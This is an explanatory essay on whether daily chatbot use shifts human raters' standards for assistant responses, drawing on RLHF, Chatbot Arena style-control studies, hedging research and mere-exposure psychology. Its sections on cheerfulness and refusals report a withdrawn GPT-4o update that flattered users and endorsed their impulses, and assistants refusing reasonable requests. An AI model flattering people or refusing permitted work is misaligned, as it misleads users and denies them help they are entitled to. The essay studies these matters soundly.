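# How habitual chatbot use shapes raters' standards for a good assistant response

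## What does it mean for a rater to have a standard?

Developers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT use people's judgments of responses to train or rank their models. The people who make these judgments are called raters. Some are contractors paid to work through batches of responses. Others vote for free on a public website or press a thumbs-up button while doing their own work. Each rater applies a standard, an idea of what a good response is, but few write it down.

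Assistants often answer in bulleted lists, hedge their advice, open cheerfully and refuse in stock phrases. These are conventions, meaning features that recur across responses even though the content does not require them. Many raters now also see these conventions in chatbots they use for their own purposes, daily or almost daily. This habitual use may teach them to treat the conventions as a sign of quality. There is little direct evidence that it does, and part of the difficulty is saying exactly what would have to change in a rater.

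### From a judgment to an assistant

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, who first wrote sample responses for the model to imitate and then ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. Each ranking was broken down into preference labels, which record which of two responses the contractor ranked higher. A ranking of four responses yields six labels, and a ranking of nine yields 36.

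The researchers used these labels to train a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Training pushes that number up for the response the rater preferred and down for the other. The gap between two numbers has a definite meaning. If the responses A and B receive the rewards r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a rater picks A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

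so the difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds. In the last stage the assistant wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty that kept the assistant from straying too far from its starting point. This stage used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels.

The reward model receives only raters' choices, and it extends the raters' preferences to responses that no rater saw. Raters may favour bullets because bullets help them or because they are used to seeing bullets. The labels look the same in both cases, so the reward model learns the same thing.

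Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their method aligned InstructGPT to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people". The group was fairly coherent, with members agreeing with one another about 73% of the time. A second group, who had labelled none of the training data, agreed among themselves about 77% of the time and liked InstructGPT about as much as the first group did. Both groups worked before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so daily ChatGPT use did not shape their standards.

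Newer assistants learn from more sources. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains ChatGPT on a mixture of reward signals, and that an April 2025 update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after launch. The company thinks the clicks probably made things worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable responses. But the update combined several changes, so the case doesn't show how much the clicks contributed.

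### Who still comes to the task without the habit

Only people who use ChatGPT can give a thumbs-up in it. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports more than 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), which draws on the company's own usage data, indicates that people use the product more often and for a wider range of tasks over time.

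Surveys of the general public show more modest chatbot use. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 49% use chatbots and 24% do so daily. The share who use ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44%. About half of US adults therefore still have no chatbot habit, but they are not typical of adults as a whole. Pew Research Center's *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (2026) found that 77% of those aged 65 and over never use one, against 34% of those under 30. Most non-users have no interest in chatbots, and two thirds think they are unlikely to start using one within a year.

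People who don't use chatbots habitually seldom volunteer to compare chatbot responses. Pew's 24% figure is for adults, not raters, so we can only guess what share of paid raters use chatbots every day, but it is surely higher. A developer who wanted raters without the habit would have to look for them, and would find them mostly among older people, who differ from other raters in many other ways.

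### Choosing the better response, accepting a good one

Raters make relative and absolute judgments, and habitual chatbot use could affect one kind without affecting the other. In a relative judgment, the rater sees responses side by side and says which is better. In an absolute judgment, the rater scores a response or decides whether it is good enough, comparing it only with a standard they have in mind.

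The rankings used to train InstructGPT are relative. The reward model predicts a rater's choices only from the differences between rewards, so adding ten points to every response's reward would not change the predictions. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero themselves, at the average score of the contractors' own sample responses. If a rater becomes stricter about everything but still puts responses in the same order, we can't detect the change from rankings.

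A thumbs-down is an absolute verdict on a single response. So is a score from 1 to 7, which Ouyang and colleagues collected to evaluate their models. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a prompt to two anonymous models, collects both comparisons and absolute verdicts. A visitor can compare the responses by voting for one or calling a tie, or can reject both by voting "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found that "both are bad" votes on unchanged models became steadily more common, while the choices between those models showed no trend in 2024.

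Even at a single moment, a rater's scores and direct choices can disagree. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people score responses one at a time and, separately, choose between the same responses in pairs. When the scores were converted into choices (a 5 beats a 4), they disagreed with the direct choices in 58% of 500 comparisons. Some of that is noise, since the human raters matched one another on only about 63% of the direct choices, and a tie on one side with a winner on the other also counted as a disagreement. But the paper also reports that raters gave higher scores to denser responses, yet favored accuracy when choosing between two responses.

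Neither choosing between responses side by side nor rating them one at a time protects against conventions in itself. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of language models as judges, warns that a bias towards long-winded responses is more likely to appear when responses are compared than when each is rated alone. But Bansal and colleagues saw no such bias in their human raters, whose preferred responses were no longer than the others.

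### One piece of advice, two raters

In an invented example, someone's knee has ached since they took up running, and they ask an assistant what to do. Two responses give the same advice, which is to spend two weeks running only as far as the knee stays comfortable, then lengthen the runs gradually, and to see a physiotherapist if the knee swells or hurts at rest. One response is a bulleted list in which every item starts with "you may want to consider" and the last line says that all runners are different. The other is two plain paragraphs. The comparison is fair only if the hedges express no real doubt about the advice. If they did, they would be part of the content, and the response without them would make a stronger claim.

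Suppose a rater who has used a chatbot every day for two years picks a response written as a list, while a rater who has never used one picks a response written in paragraphs. At least four different effects of daily use could produce the daily user's choice or occur alongside it.

Daily chatbot use may have changed what the rater *likes*. Lists have become pleasant to read, much as a familiar typeface is, and the rater would choose one for private reading without considering what an assistant should write. This kind of change shows up directly in side-by-side choices.

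Or habitual use may have changed the *acceptance threshold*, the quality a response must reach before the rater accepts it. The daily user has seen assistants ask which knee, how far and on what surface, and now finds both responses too generic to be useful. This rater might still pick either one if forced to choose. The rating form records the change only if it has an option such as a thumbs-down or a "both are bad" button.

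Practice can also sharpen *perception*. Someone who reads chatbot prose all day may notice that "you may want to consider" adds nothing, or that neither response specifies a pace for "gradually". They may also recognise the list at a glance as machine writing, a separate skill that could lead them to rate it higher or lower. Better perception of flaws and a higher threshold both produce more rejections, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the two cannot be distinguished from votes alone.

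A fourth possibility is that a standard is a *belief* about what an assistant's answer should look like. The daily user might enjoy the paragraphs more and still mark them down because assistants are supposed to answer in bullets. Rating forms sometimes encourage this reasoning. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, gave their raters a box for output "inappropriate for customer assistant". There is some evidence that such expectations affect ratings. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), in a review of research on how assistants communicate, describes an experiment with scripted customer-service chatbots in which an informal style felt warmer but did not change overall ratings. People rated the interaction higher when the style matched how they expected a chatbot to address them. However, expectations need not come from habitual use. Paid raters also receive written instructions, and a rater may favour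 bullets because an employer's guidelines praise "clear structure".

Asking raters for their reasons does little to separate the four. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers from social media, nearly all of them technical people and 92% of them daily users of AI tools. When asked how they judge a response, 92% named correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with their own way of working. But daily users could mean bullets by "clarity" while newcomers mean paragraphs, and the paper notes that people who share a criterion may interpret it differently.

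The choices could also have been reversed. *Mind the Style* (2026), which reviews earlier work on chatbot experience, reports that experienced users tend to put efficiency and clarity first, while novices may respond better to friendly, supportive language that makes the exchange less uncertain. On that account, the gentle hedges would reassure the newcomer, while the daily user would want two direct paragraphs.

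### The claim and its rivals

In the knee example, the dispute is over w, the weight a rater gives to the convention, which here is the hedged list. If c is the worth of the advice, the list's reward is c + w and the paragraphs' reward is c. The advice is the same in both, so c cancels and the odds of picking the list depend only on w. When w is 0, the rater picks each response half the time. When w is 1, the rater picks the list about 73% of the time, and when w is −1, about 27%.

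The central claim is that exposure itself raises w, meaning that a person who sees a convention every day gives it more weight than they otherwise would, with content held equal. The comparison has to be with the same person without that exposure, because daily users may have liked tidy lists to begin with. Content has to be equal because bulleted responses may often come from better models, so raters who prefer them may be rewarding better advice.

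Usefulness is the hardest alternative to habit to rule out. Lists are quick to scan, and someone who reads dozens of responses a day has good reason to value that and plenty of practice at using it. Usefulness would also make w rise with experience, so a rise in w can't distinguish it from habit. But a rater who values lists for their usefulness should want one for a recipe and not for a letter of condolence, while a rater with a habit would carry some of the preference over to the letter.

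A second rival explanation predicts the opposite, that w falls because people tire of what they see too often. The experienced users in *Mind the Style* preferred efficiency to warmth, which would fit this explanation for cheerful or soothing language but would fit the usefulness account equally well.

Raters may also come to demand more, so that their threshold rises, w stays the same, and they reject more responses of every style. The Arena votes look most like this. They do not rule out the central claim, though, because a convention that both responses share cancels out of the comparison, just as the advice does. If two models both answer in bullets, a voter's growing attachment to bullets will not affect the choice between them. Nobody can check the log for such a shift, because the data that Chen and colleagues analysed contain no response text and no record of which other chatbots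 the voters used.

More than one of these accounts may be true of the same person, since each convention has its own w. A rater could grow sick of cheerful openings while coming to expect bullets, and a study that combined both into a single style score might find no change.

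## Which assistant conventions do raters reward today?

In the knee example, one rater's choices were enough to show w because both responses gave the same advice. Real responses rarely match so closely in content, so people who run public chatbot rankings have tried to separate style from content statistically. Their estimates are the best guide to what raters reward now. They are reliable for formatting and moderately reliable for tone. Research on hedging mostly concerns older models, and research on refusals barely covers their style.

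### Putting style into a ranking

A ranking such as Chatbot Arena's uses many votes comparing pairs of models to give each model a single strength, β. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It uses the same formula as InstructGPT's reward model, with the strengths of two models in place of the rewards of two responses. The ranking uses the strengths that best fit the recorded votes.

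Style control adds measurable features of the responses to the same formula. For each feature f, such as the number of bold phrases, the analyst takes the difference Δ(f) between A's response and B's, and estimates a weight γ(f) together with the strengths. If the models have strengths β(A) and β(B), the predicted probability that a voter picks A's response is

1 / (1 + e^−(β(A) − β(B) + Σ γ(f)·Δ(f)))

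The sum runs over all the features. If γ is positive for bold type, voters comparing two equally strong models tend to pick the response with more of it. So γ is a crowd's version of w, but less trustworthy, because style control only adjusts for each model's average strength, and any model responds better to some prompts than to others. If a model also uses more bold type in its more thorough responses, the γ for bold type will include some of the effect of thoroughness.

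In August 2024 many followers of Chatbot Arena wondered why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang responded in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* by controlling for length and for the number of headers, bold phrases and lists. They measured length in tokens (word fragments) and divided the difference between two responses by their combined length. Responses of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33 on this measure, and responses of 500 and 520 tokens by only 0.02. With these controls, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Length had the largest weight, and formatting mattered much less. Li and colleagues warned that longer responses may simply be better, and said they hoped to run randomised trials to find out.

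### Bold type, headers and lists

The most detailed recent estimates come from Compar:IA, a site the French government launched in October 2024. It works much like Chatbot Arena, and visitors can continue the conversation before they vote. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,113 French-language votes on 116 models, leaving out ties. Because people sometimes kept chatting after they voted, the researchers reconstructed what each voter could see at the time and ignored everything later.

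Researchers found that bold type was associated with 19% higher odds of winning for each standard deviation of difference in its use, roughly an ordinary gap between two responses. For two equally strong models, that raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 54%. On the scale that ranking sites use, where a 400-point lead means tenfold odds, it equals about 30 points.

The other features had smaller weights, and every weight depended on what else was in the formula. The table shows the change in the odds of winning per standard deviation of each feature, in three versions of the analysis by Zilinskas and colleagues.

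| Feature | Feature alone | All five formatting features | Length and language added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |

A feature's effect looks largest when measured alone because heavily formatted responses tend to combine headers, lists and bold type, so the estimate for one includes some of the effect of the others. Longer responses also contain more formatting, so leaving out length inflates the estimates in a similar way. The last column uses only the 127,092 votes for which the researchers could compute every language measure. On those votes, the estimate for bold type was +20.4% before they controlled for length and language, so the smaller sample does not explain the fall to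 11%.

Responses with more list items lose almost all of their advantage over rivals when bold type, length and wording are held equal, and the remaining 1.7% could be chance. This weakens any simple claim that raters reward bullets, but it doesn't show that voters are indifferent to lists. Lists often appear with bold type and extra length, and the formula has to split the credit among them.

Responses with a more varied vocabulary, measured as the share of different words in each stretch of 50, had 16.8% higher odds of winning. That was a larger increase than for any formatting feature, though varied vocabulary isn't an assistant convention. Voters can see bold type at a glance but have to read to notice vocabulary, so at least some of them seem to be reading.

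If raters reward formatting because it is useful, it should matter more for some tasks than others. Bold type was associated with 39% higher odds on requests for advice and 35% on summaries, but only 15% on writing tasks. For translations, where emphasis is of little use, the estimate was negative but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. This pattern looks more like usefulness than a general habit of preferring bold type. The evidence is rough, however, because the researchers sorted prompts by keyword, had not checked the sorting on this data, and left about a third of prompts under "other".

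Bold type also mattered less in longer conversations. It was associated with 30% higher odds of winning when people voted after a single exchange, and 7% higher odds when they voted after several. Perhaps voters rely on visible structure until they have seen enough of a model to judge it in other ways. But people choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may differ from those who don't.

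Scale AI's model ranking shows similar preferences for length and formatting. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that occasionally asks people, mid-conversation, to compare their current model's response with another's. A response 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, lost 20% and tied the rest. These raw win rates include any advantage in substance that wordier models have. In a regression with style controls, people also preferred richer formatting.

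The same regression gave loading time a positive weight. Scale AI doubts that people enjoy waiting and guesses that they take a delay as a sign of careful thought, though it concedes that an unmeasured factor may be responsible. A positive weight for bold type likewise doesn't prove that voters like it.

Controlling for formatting did not bring a ranking of models into closer agreement with tests of what they can do. Zilinskas and colleagues tried seven such tests, in areas such as science, mathematics and coding. The adjusted ranking agreed slightly less well with all seven, although every difference was within the margin of error. If formatting were pure distraction, the adjusted ranking should have agreed better. Better models may format more because clear structure is part of a good response. The adjustment still changed the places of individual models considerably, moving Mistral Large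 2512 from 3rd to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th.

### How assistants came to write in bullets

Assistants' heavy formatting comes at least partly from training beyond text prediction. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) replaced all the words in models' responses with a placeholder, leaving only formatting such as headers, bold type, bullets and code blocks. A classifier trained on what remained identified which of five commercial assistants had written a response 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. For four base models, which are trained only to continue text, its accuracy was 39%, compared with 25% by chance. Sun and colleagues suspect that accuracy was low for base models because they mostly write plain text.

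The formatting habits therefore seem to arise in post-training, the stage in which developers turn a base model into an assistant. They could come from the sample responses that developers commission or from the preference labels that raters supply. Differences between assistants suggest that the developers are responsible. ChatGPT tended to put the key point of each list item in bold, while Claude wrote many responses with no bold type or headers at all. If every developer had followed a general taste for bold type, their assistants should have looked more alike. Still, developers hire different raters and give them different instructions, which could produce some of the variety.

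Developers often train models on text from other models, which spreads conventions without any rater's involvement. Sun and colleagues took two base models from different companies and trained both on the same collection of dialogues written by ChatGPT. Their classifier could distinguish the two models' text 96.5% of the time before this training but only 59.8% afterwards, not much better than chance. A habit that one company chose can therefore turn up in assistants from several others. A rater who sees the same kind of list in each could easily take it for general agreement about what a response should look like.

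### Hedges

Hedging can express doubt about a fact, as in "I think it's Nouakchott", or soften advice that the assistant does not doubt, as in "you may want to consider resting the knee". Only the softened advice is a convention. Researchers have mostly studied expressions of doubt, and early studies found that raters marked them down.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed models to write some responses in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way and others with authority. Crowdworkers then scored the responses from 1 to 5 without seeing the instructions. Cautious responses got the worst scores. Across all the responses, the correlation between perceived assertiveness and perceived quality was 0.68. Hosking and colleagues could not tell which caused the other, since a good response may sound more assertive because it is good. The cautious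 instruction was also extreme, because it made models write as if they were unfamiliar with the topic, which goes much further than saying "you may want to consider".

The researchers also checked a sample of responses themselves and compared their findings with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors when a response was assertive. They also thought cautious responses contained more errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer, partly because cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims. The raters seem to have wrongly taken tone as evidence of accuracy.

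Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for the same bias in data that developers use for training. They searched four public collections of preference labels for phrases that express certainty or doubt. In direct comparisons, raters preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. They also preferred plain texts, which expressed neither certainty nor doubt, to emphatic ones.

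Part of this dislike may be sensible, because hedged answers may be more likely to be wrong. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models multiple-choice questions and encouraged them to state their confidence, hedged answers were right 32% of the time and emphatic ones 53%. The preference collections contain different questions, so we can't tell how much of the 9% this difference in accuracy explains.

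A small preference in the labels can become a large one in a reward model. Zhou and colleagues gave a reward model trained on these collections a question about a capital city, followed by the opening of a reply. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The gaps may be smaller for full responses, since these openings were fragments such as "I think it's" with no answer attached, but the ordering matches the raters' dislike of hedges.

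In the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families, base models hedged more often than they expressed certainty, and models trained on preference labels did the opposite. A GPT-3 version trained on sample responses but not on preference labels still behaved like the base model, so raters are a likely cause of the decline in hedging about facts.

Hedging about facts is apparently still rare. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that models tend to put helpfulness and decisiveness ahead of expressing uncertainty. People's reactions to hedging are more mixed than the early labels suggest. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty increased people's trust and satisfaction. People seem to appreciate hedges that appear only when the model is likely to be wrong, which is when they are useful.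 In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), participants relied too much on emphatic answers in every language tested. But trusting or relying on a response is different from preferring it to another, so we can't tell from these newer results whether today's raters would still choose the unhedged response.

In one experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people quickly learned how to interpret an assistant's hedges. Participants played 50 rounds of a trivia game with an imaginary assistant called Marvin, choosing each time whether to trust his answer or look it up. They gained a point for trusting a right answer and lost one for trusting a wrong answer. When Marvin was emphatic only about right answers and hedged only wrong ones, participants had learned the pattern almost perfectly after about 20 rounds. In another version, he gave five confident wrong answers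 early on and then became reliable. Participants made the right decision in 86% of the reliable rounds, compared with 98% for those whose Marvin had started out too timid. The early errors had changed how participants interpreted his phrases, even after he improved. The game measured reliance rather than liking, and each version had only about 25 participants, but it shows that exposure to one assistant's way of speaking can affect how people judge what it tells them later.

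None of this explains why assistants would soften their advice. If preference labels discourage hedging in general, softened advice probably survives because developers want it, for example to avoid sounding like a doctor. Developers can preserve it through reward signals. OpenAI's take into account whether a response is safe and whether it follows the company's written rules for model behaviour. But the studies of factual doubt don't show that raters dislike "you may want to consider", which many people may find polite.

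### Cheerfulness

Raters seem to like an upbeat tone. In 2025, Arena, the organisation that runs Chatbot Arena, had a language model sort responses into five tones from "very negative" to "very positive". Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral responses lost to every tone except negative. Even very negative responses beat neutral ones slightly more often than not, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them and enjoy it.

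A win rate of 64% corresponds to 78% higher odds, but this can't be compared with the much smaller effect of bold type on Compar:IA, because Arena's win rates don't adjust for which model wrote the response, and a cheerful model may also be a good one. When Arena added tone and emoji to its style control, a positive tone kept a strong advantage. Expressive models such as Grok-3 dropped in the ranking, and the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. This analysis still relies on existing votes, so cheerful responses may have been better in ways that the style control left out.

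Arena's list of models that dropped also included a disputed entry, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. Meta entered it in Chatbot Arena in April 2025, when it released a different version of Llama 4 Maverick. The site, then called LMArena, described the entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and complained that Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the rules did not specifically forbid customised entries, and Meta replied that this version was optimised for chat and that it tests many versions.

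LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental version's responses as consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. The version Meta had released did much worse when LMArena added it. TechEDT's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* puts it in 32nd place, based on a social media post.

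The two Mavericks come close to a natural experiment, since the same developer offered one version tuned to please voters and one that was not. But the tuned version differed in length, formatting and perhaps substance as well as tone, so the gap in rank can't be attributed to cheerfulness. Meta chose the style, apparently because it expected voters to reward it, so it is also hard to say whether the style came from raters or from the developer.

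The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in the same month was even more agreeable. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched it, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI's testers knew the company's written rules for model behaviour well, and part of their job was to judge how a model feels in use, whereas users were judging whatever responses they happened to get. In this case, raters' approval differed from the developer's standard, and OpenAI concluded that its developers should sometimes overrule that approval. The company also believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The result therefore depended on both the users'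 clicks and the company's decision about how much weight to give them.

An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's flattery to a focus on "short-term feedback" that did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This raises the possibility that people enjoy flattery at first and then tire of it. But OpenAI published no ratings showing that the same users came to like the model less, and it withdrew the model too quickly to reveal much about habit. Flattery also affects more than tone, since agreeing with someone's bad idea changes the advice.

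### Refusals

Raters are harsh on refusals when the request is reasonable. In their first experiment, Hosking and colleagues asked one group of crowdworkers to mark 900 outputs for ten kinds of error, and a separate group to score the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. They then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, more than getting the facts wrong. Crowdworkers also agreed more on whether a response was a refusal (0.94, where 1 is complete agreement) than on whether it contained a factual error (0.64). Refusals are easier to notice, which may explain some of the difference in penalty.

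The tasks in this experiment were to summarise news articles, write product descriptions and explain how to do things. An assistant rarely has a good reason to decline any of these, and a refusal left the person with nothing. The scores therefore measure how much raters penalise unnecessary refusals. The experiment did not test how people judge justified refusals, or whether a refusal's wording makes a difference.

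Refusals may also have influenced public rankings in ways that style control misses. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* compares responses from GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and gives one reader's impression that GPT-4o-mini used distinctive lists and line breaks and that Claude tended to refuse slightly too many requests. Li and colleagues controlled only for length and formatting, though they mentioned words associated with refusal as a feature that someone could add. Some of the apparent preference for GPT-4o-mini's style may therefore have been annoyance at Claude's refusals.

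To test whether raters reward the conventional style of refusal, researchers would need to show them two refusals of the same request that give the same reason, one in the stock wording and the other in ordinary language. Comparing a flat "I can't help with that" with a reply that gives a reason or helps with the harmless part of the request would provide little evidence about conventions, because those replies also differ in content. Neither the crowdworkers' scores nor the vote logs contain even that comparison.

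Raters mark down refusals of ordinary requests, but developers keep refusals for other reasons. OpenAI will not launch a model that fails its safety checks, however much users like it. When a request is harmful, a developer may also instruct paid raters to prefer the refusal, and the preference label then records the developer's rule. Developers who set the line too cautiously give people refusals they didn't want, and a single line of text can have a large effect. The hidden instruction that Hosking and colleagues used to make models cautious also raised the share of unnecessary refusals from 3.5% to 24%.

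### Why popular conventions make a poor test of habit

These votes don't show that exposure to chatbots created the preferences, because they would look much the same if voters had always liked bold type or simply found it useful. Comparing studies from different years doesn't show it either. Li and colleagues found in 2024 that length mattered far more than formatting, while the 2026 Compar:IA analysis gives bold type a larger weight than length. The difference could reflect a taste that grew with use, but the two sites have different visitors, languages and models. Zilinskas and colleagues also point out that their weights are not numerically comparable with the earlier ones, because they measured the differences between responses in another way.

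If raters like bold type, training on their choices will produce assistants that use more of it, and everyone who uses those assistants will see more of it. The conventions raters like most would therefore also be the ones users see most, even if exposure had no effect on anyone's taste.

Raters' liking can't explain why a convention they dislike became common, so such conventions allow a clearer test of how exposure affects raters. Stock refusals are the best candidate, since people meet them whether they want to or not. If exposure makes conventions seem normal, daily chatbot users should penalise the stock wording less than newcomers do when both see the same two refusals. If people tire of what they see too often, daily users should penalise it more. If raters judge conventions by their usefulness, daily use should make little difference, because practice at skimming doesn't make a refusal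 more helpful. However, people who can't stand refusals may give up on chatbots, so the remaining daily users could look more tolerant even if none of them had changed.

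## Why might familiarity change what seems good?

The prediction that daily chatbot users would come to tolerate stock refusals rests on research into familiarity, most of it older than chatbots. Psychologists agree that familiarity can change a judgment, but they explain the change differently, and their explanations predict different effects on raters. Some predict that the weight w a rater gives to a convention goes up. Others predict that w goes up and later comes down, or that it stays the same while the acceptance threshold moves.

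### Liking what is already familiar

Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, argued that people come to like a thing simply by meeting it repeatedly, even if it brings them no reward, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. Some of his evidence was correlational. He asked 100 students to pick the more favourable word in each of 154 pairs of opposites, and in 126 pairs most of them chose the word that appears more often in print. People also preferred common flowers to rare ones. But he recognised that such findings prove little about cause, since people may grow many roses because they like them. Similarly, conventions such as bulleted lists may be common because people like them.

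Zajonc therefore controlled the exposure himself. He showed 72 people invented seven-letter words, which he described as Turkish, for about two seconds at a time, and had them say each word aloud. Some words appeared once and others 2, 5, 10 or 25 times. He varied which words each group saw often, so the sound of a word could not explain the result. Participants then guessed how good or bad each word's meaning was, on a scale from 0 to 6. All 12 words got better ratings from the people who had seen them more often. The effect also appeared for all but one of a set of Chinese-like characters, which participants only looked at. It appeared again for 9 of 12 yearbook photographs of men, which participants rated by how much they might like the man.

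His explanation was that people are wary of anything new and relax when nothing bad follows. In another of his experiments, unfamiliar words raised skin conductance, a sign of arousal, but the rise shrank over the first seven or eight showings. Sluckin, Hargreaves and Colman (1983), in *Novelty and Human Aesthetic Preferences*, likewise argue that novelty evokes both fear and curiosity, and that repeated exposure can overcome the fear. This fits some chatbot conventions better than others. A newcomer to chatbots may find it odd when a machine apologises, but is not wary of bulleted lists, having seen them in manuals and leaflets for decades.

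In Zajonc's experiments with words and characters, ratings rose with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so each tenfold increase in exposures added about the same amount. He used this to explain why other researchers had found no effect with ordinary English words. If someone has already seen a word a thousand times, ten more sightings raise the total by 1%, which should barely change the rating.

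The same arithmetic applies to chatbot users if each response counts as one exposure to the assistant's style. A person who has read 1,000 responses and reads 500 more in the next month would gain only about an eighth as much liking as Zajonc's participants gained between the 1st and the 25th showing. But the difference in liking between someone who has read 10,000 responses and someone who has read 500 would be as large as the difference between a participant who saw a word 20 times and one who saw it once. A comparison of heavy and light users could therefore reveal a difference that a month-long study of experienced users would miss.

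That holds only if liking keeps rising with the logarithm of exposure. Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner, reviewing earlier work in *Liking and Memory for Musical Stimuli as a Function of Exposure*, note that liking often stops rising after about ten exposures. If the same is true of chatbot responses, anyone who has used an assistant for a week has already had most of the effect of familiarity, and it should affect heavy and light users about equally.

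Robert Bornstein pooled two decades of these experiments in a 1989 meta-analysis. The average correlation between exposure and liking was 0.26, so exposure accounted for about 7% of the variation in liking. According to Szpunar and colleagues' summary of his results, the effect was stronger for complex things, for brief showings with few repetitions, when some time passed before the rating, and when people saw a mixture of items rather than one item over and over. Chatbot responses are complex and varied, and users often rate them long after they first saw the style. These conditions favour a stronger effect. But users also read each response for much longer than a second and see the style thousands of times, both of which favour a weaker one.

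The effect of familiarity may also depend on whether people notice what they are exposed to. Bornstein and D'Agostino (1992), in *Stimulus Recognition and the Mere Exposure Effect*, start from the finding that the effect is much larger for things people perceive without awareness. Readers notice bulleted lists, so this would suggest a weaker effect for formatting than for, say, subtle patterns in sentence rhythm. However, Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, cite more recent work in which the effect was smaller or absent when people were unaware of the exposure.

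The effect does not always replicate. An article in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, describes an experiment with faces in which neither of two age groups showed it. Both groups preferred younger faces to older ones, so the researchers argue that their method could have detected an effect. They also suggest a possible "decline effect", in which a finding shrinks as evidence accumulates.

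Repeated exposure may not make stock refusals more appealing, mainly because they nearly always come with the disappointment of not getting help. Zajonc, Markus and Wilson (1974), in *Exposure Effects and Associative Learning*, repeatedly showed people things that had started out either positive or negative. Liking rose with exposure in every case except when something negative accompanied each showing. So if daily users penalise stock refusals as heavily as newcomers do, that would not be strong evidence against mere exposure. A neutral convention, such as a closing line that offers further help, would be a fairer test.

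### When repetition becomes tiresome

Liking may also fall with repetition. In 2017 Montoya and colleagues analysed 268 exposure curves from 81 articles and found that liking for visual material rose with early exposures and fell with later ones, but they found no such pattern for sounds. The evidence for the fall is a negative quadratic term in the fitted curve, which implies a peak followed by a decline. But a curve that only flattens, as a logarithm does, can also produce a negative term over a limited range, so the term doesn't prove that liking eventually falls.

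The psychologist Daniel Berlyne explained the inverted U with two opposing processes. People like a new thing more as they learn that it is harmless, but they also grow bored with it. The gain from feeling safe comes quickly and soon levels off, while boredom keeps building. Liking peaks when boredom begins to grow faster than the sense of safety.

How closely people attend to something seems to affect when they get bored with it. Szpunar and colleagues played 50 students sequences of five to nine piano tones, repeating some sequences 4 times, some 16 and some 64. Thirty students counted the tones, while the others listened to a story in one ear as the tones played quietly in the other. The students who followed the story liked a sequence more the more often they had heard it, but the counters' ratings hardly changed with repetition. With more realistic music, attentive listeners' liking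 rose and then fell, while background listeners still liked the most frequent pieces best.

Someone who asks a chatbot about a sore knee attends to the advice and may barely notice the formatting. Bullets might therefore keep gaining appeal long after a cheerful opening has become tiresome, because the user has to read the opening each time. An experiment described in *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* (Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman, 2004) also supports this. Liking rose over the first nine exposures. After 27, it had risen further if the repetition was hard to notice and fallen if it was obvious. If this applies to chatbots, users should tire first of the conventions they notice and joke about.

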